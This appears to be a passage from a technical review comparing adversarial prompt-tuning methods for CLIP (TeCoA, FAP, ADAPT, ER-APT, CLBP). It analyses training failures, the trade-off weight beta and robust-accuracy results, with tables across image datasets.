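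## What goes wrong with only a few images per class?

With the TeCoA loss, the model has to learn the classes from attacked images, and the smoothness term makes it copy the predictions on clean images, whether they are right or wrong. Both work best when the model already classifies clean images well. With only a few images per class, the model may never learn to do that, or training may succeed on the training classes and make the model worse on all the others.

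### Training can stall on adversarial images

Zhou and colleagues trained prompts with the TeCoA loss on DTD, a dataset of 47 kinds of texture, using eight images per class. In some trials the loss kept falling, but in another it levelled off soon after training began and the model learned little. They suspected that the model classified the sampled images too poorly for adversarial training to build on.

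To check this, they first trained the prompts on clean versions of the images from the failed trial. Adversarial training then worked, and clean and robust accuracy were both well above the failed trial's. The two-term loss also avoided the stall, without a separate first stage. A plausible reason is that the attack is recomputed after every update, so progress on one batch may not carry over to the next. Clean images stay the same, which gives training a fixed target.

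The stall shows up in the averages over three trials. With the TeCoA loss and eight images per class, MaPLe's prompts, which compute the image vectors from the text vectors, reached 33.20 ± 19.91% clean accuracy on DTD. Two trials near 47% and one near 5% would produce these figures. FAP, with its clean term, reached 52.13 ± 0.68%.

But the loss is only part of the cause, since prompts with separate, unlinked image and text vectors reached 51.83 ± 1.16% with the same TeCoA loss. CLIP's weakness on textures can't fully explain the failures either. On OxfordPets, where unadapted CLIP is 87.40% accurate, the MaPLe prompts averaged 55.60 ± 36.70% at eight shots, which again suggests that one trial in three failed. The model may start training much worse than CLIP with a hand-written text, because it has untrained vectors in nine layers of both encoders.

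### The smoothness term can collapse

A clean term doesn't help if training satisfies the smoothness term by making all the class texts nearly identical. This happened in some runs by Zhou and colleagues with MaPLe's prompts, where the smoothness term stayed near zero through the middle of training.

This collapse occurred at moderate values of the trade-off weight β, which varied by dataset. It did little harm on Caltech101, which contains everyday objects, but accuracy dropped sharply on some fine-grained datasets.

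The formula alone does not explain why training gets stuck there. Let $s$ measure how far apart the class texts are, with $s=0$ when they are identical. For small $s$, the two-term loss with $K$ classes is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(s)\approx \ln K - c\,s+\tfrac12\,\beta\,v\,s^2 .$$

$c$ measures how much separating the texts helps classify the clean images, and $v$ measures how much the attack changes the differences between class scores. The clean term improves in proportion to the separation $s$, but the smoothness term grows with $s^2$, so if $c$ is positive, a small enough separation lowers the loss. The best separation in this approximation is $c/(\beta v)$, which shrinks as $\beta$ or the strength of the attack grows but never reaches zero.

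The obstacle is probably that training can't move each class's text embedding separately. It changes a few shared vectors, which pass through the frozen text encoder with every class name. If these vectors dominate the encoder's output, the class names hardly affect it, and a small update moves all the text embeddings in the same way. Every class's score then changes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. As a result, the clean term is high but has almost no gradient, and the smoothness term has none because it is already at its minimum.

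FAP's reversed link, from image vectors to text vectors, is meant to prevent this by limiting how freely the texts can change. Any change to the image vectors that would make the texts more alike also changes how the model processes every image, so the collapse is harder to reach. It is still possible, because if FAP's 18 image vectors (768 numbers each) are linearly independent, a linear projection can map them to any 18 text vectors, including ones that cause a collapse.

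In the base-to-new test with FAP's full loss, Zhou and colleagues found that reversing the link raised clean accuracy on the training classes from 64.81% to 70.60% and robust accuracy from 35.26% to 39.15%. On new classes, clean accuracy rose from 45.01% to 51.79% and robust accuracy from 20.25% to 23.65%. With the TeCoA loss, which has no smoothness term to collapse, none of the four accuracies changed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

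Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation. Unlinked vectors trained with FAP's loss reached 70.06% clean and 39.04% robust accuracy on the training classes, about the same as FAP. The text vectors could change freely in that experiment, so limiting them does not seem to be essential. The damage may instead come from making the image vectors follow the text vectors.

### Results depend on the number and choice of images

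Zhou and colleagues ran FAP three times for each number of shots, at $\epsilon=1/255$. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Images per class | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unadapted CLIP) | 61.91 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 35.42 ± 7.44 | 7.88 ± 1.56 |
| 2 | 48.17 ± 1.86 | 14.05 ± 1.05 |
| 4 | 53.38 ± 3.33 | 19.59 ± 1.09 |
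| 8 | 62.17 ± 0.34 | 29.51 ± 0.42 |
| 16 | 65.32 ± 0.08 | 34.61 ± 0.28 |

With one image per class, FAP lost 26 points of clean accuracy and gained less than four points of robust accuracy. It needed eight images per class to match the clean accuracy of unadapted CLIP. With more images per class, results varied much less between runs, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the results depending less on the quality of individual images.

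The averages hide large differences between datasets. Each cell below gives FAP's clean accuracy followed by its robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 45.20 / 0.03 | 31.37 / 0.00 | 43.80 / 1.00 | 64.37 / 3.60 | 76.57 / 29.30 | 81.70 / 39.73 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 87.40 / 3.27 | 49.23 / 3.47 | 64.23 / 12.67 | 42.10 / 9.30 | 79.47 / 34.57 | 81.90 / 41.00 |
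| DTD | 47 | 43.70 / 5.07 | 18.40 / 2.40 | 18.40 / 4.33 | 31.27 / 8.07 | 52.13 / 25.77 | 55.17 / 31.33 |
| SUN397 | 397 | 62.10 / 1.20 | 49.53 / 14.93 | 54.07 / 19.30 | 56.60 / 23.20 | 60.40 / 27.23 | 62.37 / 30.27 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 62.10 / 1.57 | 49.90 / 15.40 | 48.53 / 17.83 | 51.53 / 19.60 | 52.17 / 21.53 | 52.53 / 22.90 |

FAP still fails on DTD with one to four images per class, even though it has a clean term and the reversed link. Across three runs, its clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 16.59 points at two shots and 17.60 at four. These figures are consistent with each run either working, with clean accuracy a little over 40%, or failing, with 6 or 7%. If so, two of the three runs failed at two shots and one failed at four.

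On EuroSAT, by contrast, the model had learned to classify satellite images fairly well at four shots but had almost no robustness to attack. MaPLe's prompts with the TeCoA loss reached only 29.27% clean accuracy but were more robust, with 16.13% accuracy under attack. The clean term apparently taught the classes from 40 images, while the smoothness term needed more training to take effect.

Undertraining may explain some of this. Zhou and colleagues trained for ten epochs regardless of the number of shots, so a one-shot run made roughly a sixteenth as many updates as a 16-shot run. The datasets with the most classes did comparatively well at one shot, which is consistent with this explanation because one image per class still gives them hundreds of images. Training on one image per class for 160 epochs would help separate the effect of having few images from the effect of making few updates.

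The starting model matters too. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, trained FAP from a CLIP encoder that TeCoA training had already made robust, using the larger budget of $\epsilon=4/255$. On DTD, clean accuracy rose from 24.29% before adaptation to 24.65% with one image per class and 37.41% with four. Averaged over the 11 datasets, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy rose from 16.34% to 19.55% with one image per class. This harder attack lowers the accuracies, but in these results FAP did not fall below its starting model, as it did when trained from ordinary CLIP. For very small training sets, starting from a robust encoder looks more useful than refining the loss.

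### Prompts overfit to the classes they train on

Even a successful run can make the model less robust on classes outside the training set. Chen and colleagues tracked the loss on attacked test images while training on Caltech101 at $\epsilon=4/255$. This loss stayed stable for the training classes but rose steadily for new ones. The gap between the attacked and clean losses also grew only for new classes.

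In ordinary robust overfitting, the loss on attacked test images also rises for the training classes. Here it does not, so someone who checks only those classes would miss the problem. Chen and colleagues call it "robust generalization overfitting" and attribute it to shortcuts, features that resist the attack on the training classes but don't help with other classes.

They illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which the horizontal coordinate stands for meaning and the vertical one for a shortcut. In the training data, the two classes have centres at $(1.5, 3)$ and $(-1.5,-3)$. Since the classes are twice as far apart vertically as horizontally, adversarial training relies mostly on the shortcut. In the new data, the centres are at $(1.5,-3)$ and $(-1.5,3)$, so the shortcut indicates the wrong class and robust accuracy drops to zero. The example shows how such a failure could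 arise, but they chose the shortcut and deliberately reversed it in the new data.

To remedy this, ADAPT (Adversarial Disentangled Prompt Tuning) learns extra "decoy" prompts meant to pick up the shortcuts.

1. Attack the target prompt, the one that users will keep, with three PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy.
2. Choose one decoy prompt at random from a pool of two. Train it to classify the attacked images while moving its text embeddings away from those of the hand-written texts.
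3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images, keeping it close to the hand-written texts and at right angles to the decoy.

The loss for the target prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}),y\big)+b\,\|t-t_H\|_1+c\,\cos^2(\bar t,\bar d),$$

where $t$ and $t_H$ are the class embeddings from the target prompt and the hand-written texts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar d$ are the averages over all classes for the target and decoy prompts. Chen and colleagues set $b=30$ and $c=0.05$. The loss has neither a clean term nor a smoothness term, so neither weight plays the role of β in TRADES.

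The experiments compared ADAPT with APT, an earlier method that learns text vectors using cross-entropy on adversarial images alone. For comparison with FAP, they also included ADAPT-M, a version of ADAPT with learned vectors in both encoders. All the methods started from the robust encoder and trained on 16 images per base class. The results are averages over 11 datasets at $\epsilon=4/255$.

| Method | Epochs | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
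|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder, hand-written texts | none | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 200 | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 200 | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| FAP | 10 | 58.00 | 27.96 | 39.77 | 16.17 |
| ADAPT-M | 10 | 56.82 | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 |

APT nearly doubled robust accuracy on the training classes but reduced it by a third on new ones. ADAPT recovered most of that loss without losing anything on the training classes. Its average gain in robust accuracy on new classes was 4.7 points, but about two fifths of that came from EuroSAT, where robust accuracy rose from 5.33% to 26.56%. The average gain over the other ten datasets was 3.0 points.

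On new classes, however, ADAPT did slightly worse than the hand-written texts did without any training. Only ADAPT-M was clearly more robust there, by 1.6 points. For new classes, these methods mostly limit the harm from training on other classes.

FAP overfitted much less than APT, and its two-term loss may be one reason. But FAP also trained for only ten epochs, against 200 for APT (50 on ImageNet), and the overfitting grows as training goes on. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the shorter training.

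The ablation suggests that staying close to the hand-written texts matters more than the decoys. Without the right-angle penalty, ADAPT still reached 37.52% clean and 13.16% robust accuracy on new classes, keeping most of its gain over APT in clean accuracy and nearly half of its gain in robust accuracy. Without the penalty for moving away from the hand-written texts, it reached 34.14% and 12.54%.

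One entry in the ablation is hard to interpret. The decoys influence the target prompt only through the right-angle penalty, so removing either should have the same effect. Yet Chen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 14.75% without the decoy pool and 13.16% without the penalty. Either "without the pool" means that one decoy remained, or results vary by more than a point between runs, in which case the benefit of the decoys is uncertain.

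The right-angle penalty also acts on the average text embedding, which adds the same amount to every class's score and so never affects which class scores highest. This part of the penalty can help only indirectly, through the shared prompt vectors.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for new classes. They assume that image features split into a meaningful part and a shortcut part, and that the hand-written texts classify the meaningful part correctly by some margin. The target prompt then keeps this accuracy if it stays close enough to those texts and avoids the shortcut part. But the hand-written texts already satisfy both conditions perfectly, so the theorem explains why ADAPT should do little harm to new classes but gives no reason to expect an improvement.

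### How β changes the results

The trade-off weight β affects several of these failures because it sets how much the smoothness term counts relative to learning the classes. Zhou and colleagues varied β in FAP's base-to-new test with 16 images per class.

| Accuracy (%) | β = 1.0 | β = 1.5 | β = 2.0 | β = 2.5 | β = 3.0 | β = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, clean | 71.95 | 70.60 | 68.46 | 68.44 | 67.15 | 66.49 |
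| Base, robust | 36.31 | 39.15 | 40.36 | 41.38 | 40.58 | 39.04 |
| New, clean | 52.47 | 51.79 | 46.99 | 48.49 | 46.15 | 41.57 |
| New, robust | 22.34 | 23.65 | 23.73 | 23.90 | 22.84 | 20.64 |

On the training classes, clean accuracy keeps falling as β increases, from 71.95% to 66.49%, while robust accuracy peaks at 41.38% with β = 2.5 and then falls. A β above 2.5 therefore has no advantage in this test. In the 2019 TRADES experiment on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still rising at β = 5. FAP's extra factor for feature similarity explains some of the difference. The factor is close to 2 when clean and attacked embeddings are similar, so β = 2.5 can act like nearly 5 in the plain two-term loss.

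The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The sweep has no error bars, but in FAP's main experiment robust accuracy on the training classes had a standard deviation of 2.15 points across three runs. The differences between β = 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 are smaller than that. The steady fall in clean accuracy is more reliable, because clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.82 points in the main experiment.

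On new classes, raising β reduces clean accuracy more and improves robust accuracy less. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The main experiments use β = 1.5, a sensible compromise for someone who expects new classes.

### Adjusting β during training

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents ER-APT, which uses the two-term loss without FAP's feature-similarity factor. ER-APT gives each term its own weight and changes the weights after each epoch. It divides each term's loss in the current epoch by its loss in the previous one to get the ratios $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{smooth}}$. A term whose loss falls quickly has a low ratio and gets a lower weight.

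The method starts with weights of 1 for the clean term and 1.5 for the smoothness term. Dividing the second weight by the first gives the effective trade-off weight,

$$\beta_{\text{effective}}=1.5\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{smooth}}-r_{\text{clean}}}{T}\Big).$$

Suppose the clean term falls by 20% in an epoch and the smoothness term by 5%. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.95, and with $T=1$, as in the main experiments, β rises from 1.5 to 1.74. When both terms fall at the same rate, β returns to 1.5. The method therefore adjusts β temporarily around a value that someone still has to choose. CAPT's adaptive weight doesn't set β either, since it only divides the smoothness term between two reference predictions.

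ER-APT also changes the training attack. It starts each round with nine perturbations per image and improves them all with a gradient step. It then keeps the three that raise the loss most and creates six more by adding noise to these three or blending pairs of them. After the last round, the prompts train on the best three. In the base-to-new test, ER-APT beat FAP on the training classes by 1.2 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 in robust accuracy. On new classes, it led by 4.3 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 in robust accuracy. Training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long on the four datasets with reported times.

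In the ablation, most of the gain came from the new attack. Removing either the attack or the dynamic weights lowered nearly all the accuracies, but removing the attack had a larger effect. The weighting also seems to have a small effect when $T$ is varied. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2, which roughly halves the adjustments, lowered 16-shot robust accuracy from 43.50% to 43.07% on OxfordPets and from 32.03% to 31.37% on DTD, but raised it from 70.53% to 71.57% on Caltech101.

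Jia and colleagues' ER-APT did not solve the low-shot problem on DTD either. Its clean accuracy was 19.47% with one image per class, 20.03% with two and 32.70% with four, within two points of FAP each time. On OxfordPets at four shots, however, ER-APT reached 62.40%, well above FAP's 42.10%.

### Choosing β without a large validation set

The usual way to choose β is to compare several values on labelled images that the model has not trained on, but few-shot training leaves hardly any. Setting aside four of the 16 images per class on EuroSAT gives 40 validation images. At a robust accuracy of 40%, the standard error is then almost 8 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap between β = 1.0 and β = 2.5 in FAP's sweep. Four-fold cross-validation, which uses each of the 160 images for validation once, reduces the error to about 4 points but requires four training runs for every β. Neither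 method works with one image per class, because that image is needed for training.

A more practical approach is to choose β on other datasets with plenty of labels and reuse that value for the new task. This works only if the loss and code stay the same. CAPT uses β = 100, FAP 1.5 and Adversarial Prompt Distillation 0.2, and some of this variation may come from differences in code. For example, PyTorch's KL function averages over classes as well as images by default, which divides the penalty by the number of classes. A value chosen on other datasets can also fail on a new one, since the collapse with MaPLe's prompts occurred at different values of β on different datasets.

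The training losses can help detect failure without validation data. If the smoothness term is near zero while the clean term stays near $\ln K$ (3.85 for DTD's 47 classes), the model has probably collapsed. The trainer can then restart with a lower β or different initial vectors. A clean term that levels off while still high suggests a stall.

Unlabelled images can help as well. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus boundary error, and boundary error can't exceed the share of all images whose prediction an attack changes, which can be measured without labels. The few labelled images are then needed only to estimate clean accuracy. That estimate is essential because a collapsed model, whose prediction never changes, would otherwise look perfectly robust.

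Even with a large validation set, one would still have to choose how to weigh robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If a share $a$ of a model's input images are attacked, its overall accuracy is $(1-a)$ times its clean accuracy plus $a$ times its robust accuracy. Based on FAP's results for the training classes, β = 1.0 is the best of the values tested when fewer than about a third of images are attacked, β = 1.5 is best from there up to about half, and β = 2.5 is best above that. On new classes, β = 1.5 gives higher overall accuracy than β = 2.5 until more than 90% of images are attacked.

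## How much does the two-term loss gain over training on adversarial images alone?

FAP changed both the loss and the direction of the link between the image and text vectors, so measuring the benefit of the loss requires changing it alone, with the same prompt design. Zhou and colleagues did this for three prompt designs, all with learned vectors for both encoders.

### The same prompts with each loss

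The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets in the base-to-new test, with 16 images per training class and $\epsilon=1/255$. Each cell lists the result for the TeCoA loss first, then for FAP's full loss, which includes its factor for feature similarity.

| Prompts | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 58.95 → 70.06 | 32.37 → 39.04 | 46.92 → 48.95 | 21.61 → 22.48 |
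| Image vectors computed from text vectors (MaPLe) | 58.01 → 64.81 | 30.66 → 35.26 | 43.06 → 45.01 | 18.68 → 20.25 |
| Text vectors computed from image vectors (FAP) | 57.96 → 70.60 | 30.10 → 39.15 | 43.73 → 51.79 | 19.01 → 23.65 |

FAP's loss improved all twelve accuracies. On the training classes, the unlinked prompts gained 11.11 points of clean accuracy and 6.67 points of robust accuracy. On new classes, they gained only 2.03 and 0.87 points, far less than the standard deviations across runs with the TeCoA loss (7.41 and 3.86 points).

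FAP's own prompts gained more on new classes, but that result comes from an ablation without error bars. In the main experiment, FAP reached 49.58% clean and 21.86% robust accuracy on new classes, each about two points lower than in the ablation. The 21.86% is almost the same as the 21.61% robust accuracy that unlinked prompts reached with the TeCoA loss.

A small gain on new classes is consistent with the overfitting that Chen and colleagues observed in adversarial prompt tuning. They suggest the model learns to undo the particular perturbation patterns the attack produces on the training classes. Adding a loss term on clean images would not obviously prevent this.

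Learning vectors on the text side appears to matter more than the choice of loss. With the TeCoA loss, image prompts and hand-written texts reached only 31.68% clean and 14.43% robust accuracy on the training classes. However, these prompts also had different training settings, and on aircraft, food and human actions they scored about 2%, close to chance. Failed training therefore explains some of their deficit, so the comparison with FAP is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

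### Most of the gain comes from avoiding failed runs

FAP's loss also made the results much more consistent across runs. For the unlinked prompts, it reduced the standard deviation of clean accuracy on the training classes from 11.67 to 1.30 points. With only adversarial images, some runs worked and others failed.

With unlinked prompts and the TeCoA loss, clean accuracy on the training classes had a standard deviation of at least 9.9 points on five datasets (DTD, EuroSAT, OxfordPets, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102) and at most 1.3 points on the other six. The table averages the published results within each group and compares these prompts with FAP. FAP also links the prompt vectors, but this should matter little here, since unlinked prompts with FAP's loss do about as well as FAP.

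| Datasets | Method | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six stable | Unlinked prompts, TeCoA | 70.62 | 36.24 | 60.50 | 27.14 |
| Six stable | FAP | 69.56 | 36.24 | 57.30 | 26.49 |
| Five unstable | Unlinked prompts, TeCoA | 44.96 | 27.73 | 30.63 | 14.97 |
| Five unstable | FAP | 71.67 | 40.21 | 40.32 | 16.31 |

On the six stable datasets, FAP had no advantage over training on adversarial images alone. Its average robust accuracy on the training classes was the same to two decimal places, and its other three averages were slightly lower. FAP's whole lead comes from the five datasets on which TeCoA training was unreliable.

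On the OxfordPets training classes, for example, unlinked prompts with the TeCoA loss averaged 60.67 ± 39.22% clean and 31.80 ± 18.82% robust accuracy, while FAP averaged 87.37% and 34.13%. The TeCoA figures would result from two runs with about 88% clean and 45% robust accuracy and one with about 5% on both. If the runs did split this way, the two successful ones were about as accurate as FAP on clean images and considerably more robust.

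### The gain at different numbers of images

The next table makes the comparison in the $k$-shot test. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Images per class | Unlinked prompts, TeCoA | MaPLe prompts, TeCoA | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.47 / 9.01 | 28.22 / 8.58 | 35.42 / 7.88 |
| 2 | 37.22 / 14.18 | 34.18 / 12.36 | 48.17 / 14.05 |
| 4 | 46.70 / 18.80 | 44.05 / 18.07 | 53.38 / 19.59 |
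| 8 | 56.64 / 26.62 | 54.65 / 25.78 | 62.17 / 29.51 |
| 16 | 58.62 / 30.84 | 64.24 / 32.98 | 65.32 / 34.61 |

With one or two images per class, FAP was clearly more accurate on clean images but no more robust than unlinked prompts trained with TeCoA. Its lead in robust accuracy was largest at eight images per class, at 2.9 points over the unlinked prompts and 3.7 points over MaPLe's prompts.

At 16 images per class, FAP's lead of 1.1 points in clean accuracy over MaPLe's prompts comes entirely from EuroSAT, where FAP reached 81.70% and MaPLe's prompts reached 54.97%. On the other ten datasets, FAP's clean accuracy averaged 1.5 points lower and its robust accuracy 1.1 points higher. So where both methods train successfully, the two-term loss mainly trades a little clean accuracy for a little robustness. This benefit is much smaller than the averages in the base-to-new test suggest.

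### Which part of the loss helps?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the two-term loss's gain comes from the clean images. They added a clean term to the TeCoA loss, so that the model trains with cross-entropy on both clean and adversarial images. They used FAP's prompts throughout and left out the feature-similarity factor.

| Loss | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
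|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.96 | 30.10 | 43.73 | 19.01 |
| Clean term + TeCoA | 48.18 | 26.57 | 36.52 | 16.41 |
| Clean term + KL divergence | 71.20 | 37.70 | 49.52 | 21.18 |

Adding the clean term to TeCoA made every result worse, even clean accuracy, which fell by almost ten points on the training classes. Replacing TeCoA with the KL divergence then raised clean accuracy by 23 points and robust accuracy by 11. Clean images alone therefore do not explain FAP's gain.

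A likely reason is that TeCoA trains the model to classify attacked images correctly from the start, whereas the KL term in the two-term loss is small while the model's predictions are still nearly uniform across classes, as in the first epochs of TRADES. With the two-term loss and untrained prompts, the model can therefore learn the classes first and robustness later, without separate training stages.

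The size of the updates may also matter. On an image that the model can't yet classify, the two cross-entropies push the prompts in much the same direction, so their sum produces larger steps than TeCoA alone at the same learning rate. These larger steps might make FAP's prompts fail more often. Repeating the experiment with a lower learning rate would test this.

Failed runs could account for the whole drop in clean accuracy. If the ablation averages three runs on each of 11 datasets, as the main experiment does, one run that loses 80 points lowers the average by 2.4 points, so four more failures would lower it by about ten. The ablation has no error bars, so it doesn't establish that a clean term harms TeCoA. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the clean term alone produced FAP's improvement.

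There is no corresponding test of the KL divergence without a clean term, but that loss alone could not teach the classes.

### When the training images come from ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues also compared FAP with the original way of training image prompts with TeCoA, which uses all of ImageNet. After training, they tested each model on other datasets. The times are for one NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

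| Method | Training images | Time (days) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompts, TeCoA | 16 per class | 0.65 | 41.96 | 12.97 |
| Image prompts, TeCoA | all of ImageNet | 49.9 | 46.58 | 25.21 |
| FAP | 16 per class | 0.71 | 48.18 | 25.06 |
| FAP, prompts in more layers | 32 per class | 1.43 | 49.93 | 25.39 |

FAP nearly matched the robust accuracy of the older method trained on all of ImageNet, and had higher clean accuracy, with 1.25% of the images and a seventieth of the time. But the experiment changes the prompts as well as the loss, since the older method learns only image prompts.

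Comparisons between more similar prompts suggest that the loss contributed little to this saving. After training on 16 images per ImageNet class, unlinked prompts with TeCoA averaged 48.22% clean accuracy over ImageNet and the ten other datasets, compared with 48.03% for MaPLe's prompts and 47.76% for FAP. These averages are all within one standard deviation of each other.

Zhou and colleagues also reported that, for the unlinked prompts, FAP's loss improved robust accuracy on ten of the 11 datasets. Under AutoAttack at $\epsilon=1/255$, however, it helped on only four. The average rose from 16.98% to 17.77%, mostly because of EuroSAT, where robust accuracy rose from 4.90% to 12.70%. On the other ten datasets the average gain was 0.09 points.

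In their own 2026 comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each kind of prompt on ImageNet for five epochs and tested it with ten PGD steps at $\epsilon=1/255$. On ImageNet, FAP reached 22.33% robust accuracy. The unlinked prompts and MaPLe's prompts, both trained on adversarial images alone, reached 22.38% and 22.40%. FAP's clean accuracy was 55.15%, about two points above the others. Averaged over ImageNet and nine other datasets, FAP's robust accuracy was 23.96%, slightly below the others' 24.15% and 24.37%, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

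*TAME* (2026), which introduces a method for adapting prompts to each test image, reports results that are more favourable to FAP but depend on the image encoder. With ViT-B/32, FAP averaged 23.6% under PGD-100, compared with 21.1% for linked and 20.8% for unlinked prompts trained on adversarial images alone. With ViT-B/16, FAP averaged 22.1%, about the same as linked prompts (22.0%) and slightly below unlinked prompts (22.7%).

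In *TAME*, FAP's lead grew to almost eight points under AutoAttack with ViT-B/32, where it scored 18.9% and both alternatives scored 11.0%. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar figure for FAP with the same encoder (17.41%), but about 17% for the adversarial-only prompts. The eight-point lead is hard to rely on because the two studies' results for the adversarial-only prompts differ so much.

These small differences are consistent with the loss mainly preventing training failures. ImageNet supplies 16,000 training images of mostly familiar objects, and TeCoA training on them is stable. The loss matters more when there are few images, the classes are hard for CLIP and the prompts start untrained. Even then, it may not be the only remedy, since training on clean images first also fixed Zhou and colleagues' stalled run on DTD. Nobody has compared that two-stage approach with the two-term loss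 across many datasets, so it isn't clear how much of FAP's advantage would remain.

### A different loss with much higher scores

Liu and colleagues report far higher robust accuracy for their own method, Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP), than for any of these prompts. CLBP keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and trains two small adapter networks that pass information between the encoders.

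1. CLBP encodes a hand-written text for each class. These embeddings serve as a fixed starting point, which Liu and colleagues call the semantic anchor.
2. One adapter turns the text embeddings into prompts for the image encoder, which then encodes the image.
3. The other adapter uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the text prompts for that particular image. The new texts produce new image prompts, and CLBP encodes the image again.
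4. CLBP does all this for 32 randomly altered copies of the image, called views, and averages their class scores. Views whose embeddings agree with those of other views get more weight.

With $\ell_c$ for the averaged score of class $c$ before the softmax, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLBP}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\Big[\max_{c\ne y}\ell_c(\tilde{x})-\ell_y(\tilde{x})+1\Big]_+ +\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(2)}(x)\,\|\,p^{(2)}(\tilde{x})\big).$$

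The first term is cross-entropy on the adversarial image, as in TeCoA. The second is a margin term, which is zero once the true class leads every other class by at least one unit. The third compares the clean and adversarial predictions after dividing all the scores by 2, which makes both less certain. CLBP treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through it.

CLBP learns the classes from adversarial images, and clean images affect training only through the KL term. Its loss therefore differs from the two-term loss in TRADES, which includes cross-entropy on the clean image.

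In the cat example, the attacked scores for "cat", "fox" and "car" were 25, 26 and 20. The cross-entropy is then 1.32, the margin term 2 and the KL term 0.54. Their gradients with respect to the attacked "cat" score are −0.73, −1 and −0.25, so all three terms push that score up, but the KL term pushes it least.

The table compares CLBP with FAP at $\epsilon=1/255$. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

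| Test | FAP | CLBP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 images per class, 11 datasets | 65.32 / 34.61 | 72.67 / 65.08 |
| Base-to-new, training classes | 70.52 / 38.05 | 78.77 / 72.38 |
| Base-to-new, new classes | 49.58 / 21.86 | 62.51 / 54.92 |
| Trained on ImageNet, 10 datasets | 48.90 / 23.96 | 59.99 / 52.77 |

Only the last row contains new results for FAP. In the other rows, the figures for FAP and the adversarial-only prompts are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, except that the averages for unlinked and MaPLe prompts are swapped in the base-to-new comparison. Those rows therefore provide no independent evidence about the two-term loss.

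### How much of CLBP's lead comes from its loss?

Liu and colleagues tested parts of CLBP on DTD with 16 images per class. The last column shows how much accuracy the attack removed (clean minus robust accuracy).

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Loss to the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 55.17 | 31.33 | 23.84 |
| CLBP without the anchor or adapters | 42.44 | 35.58 | 6.86 |
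| CLBP with adversarial cross-entropy only | 60.87 | 53.55 | 7.32 |
| Full CLBP | 62.88 | 57.57 | 5.31 |

Training CLBP with adversarial cross-entropy alone gave 53.55% robust accuracy, 22 points more than FAP. Adding the margin and KL terms together raised it by another four points, about 15% of CLBP's total lead over FAP on this dataset.

In CLBP, most of those four points came from the margin term, which raised robust accuracy to 57.10% by itself. Adding the KL term, which compares the clean and adversarial predictions, brought it to 57.57%. Without the margin term, the KL term had little effect on robustness. Liu and colleagues say its main benefit was to recover clean accuracy lost to the margin term.

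The anchor and adapters raised clean accuracy by 20 points and robust accuracy by 22, but reduced the accuracy lost to the attack by only 1.6 points, so they mainly helped the model recognise textures. Even without them, CLBP lost far less accuracy to the attack than FAP did. This version presumably still averaged over views, because the experiment varied only the anchor and the adapters.

A separate test of the same trained model varied the number of views. It used DTD again but with the larger budget of $\epsilon=4/255$.

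| Views | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 10.26 | 19.44 | 47.21 | 46.63 | 47.67 | 47.34 |

Using one view instead of 32 removed 37 of the 47 points, a far greater effect than any loss term had. Eight views worked as well as 32 and cut the time per image from 0.227 to 0.092 seconds.

These 37 points may overstate the benefit of averaging, because CLBP trains on averaged predictions and a single altered view is an unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with one view, which would show how much of the drop is unrelated to the attack. The budget also differs from the loss ablation's, so the two effects can't simply be added. The sudden rise between two and four views is odd, since averaging out noise should help more gradually. It coincides with having enough views for CLBP's weighting, which by default compares each view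 with four views, possibly including itself.

Defences applied only at test time also suggest that the views matter more than the loss. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, one such defence, SCC, reached 49.71% robust accuracy without adversarial training, three points below CLBP and more than twice FAP's figure. In *TAME*, prompts trained on ImageNet reached 23.8% under PGD with ViT-B/32. Adapting them to each test image, using 256 versions of it, raised this to 47.9%.

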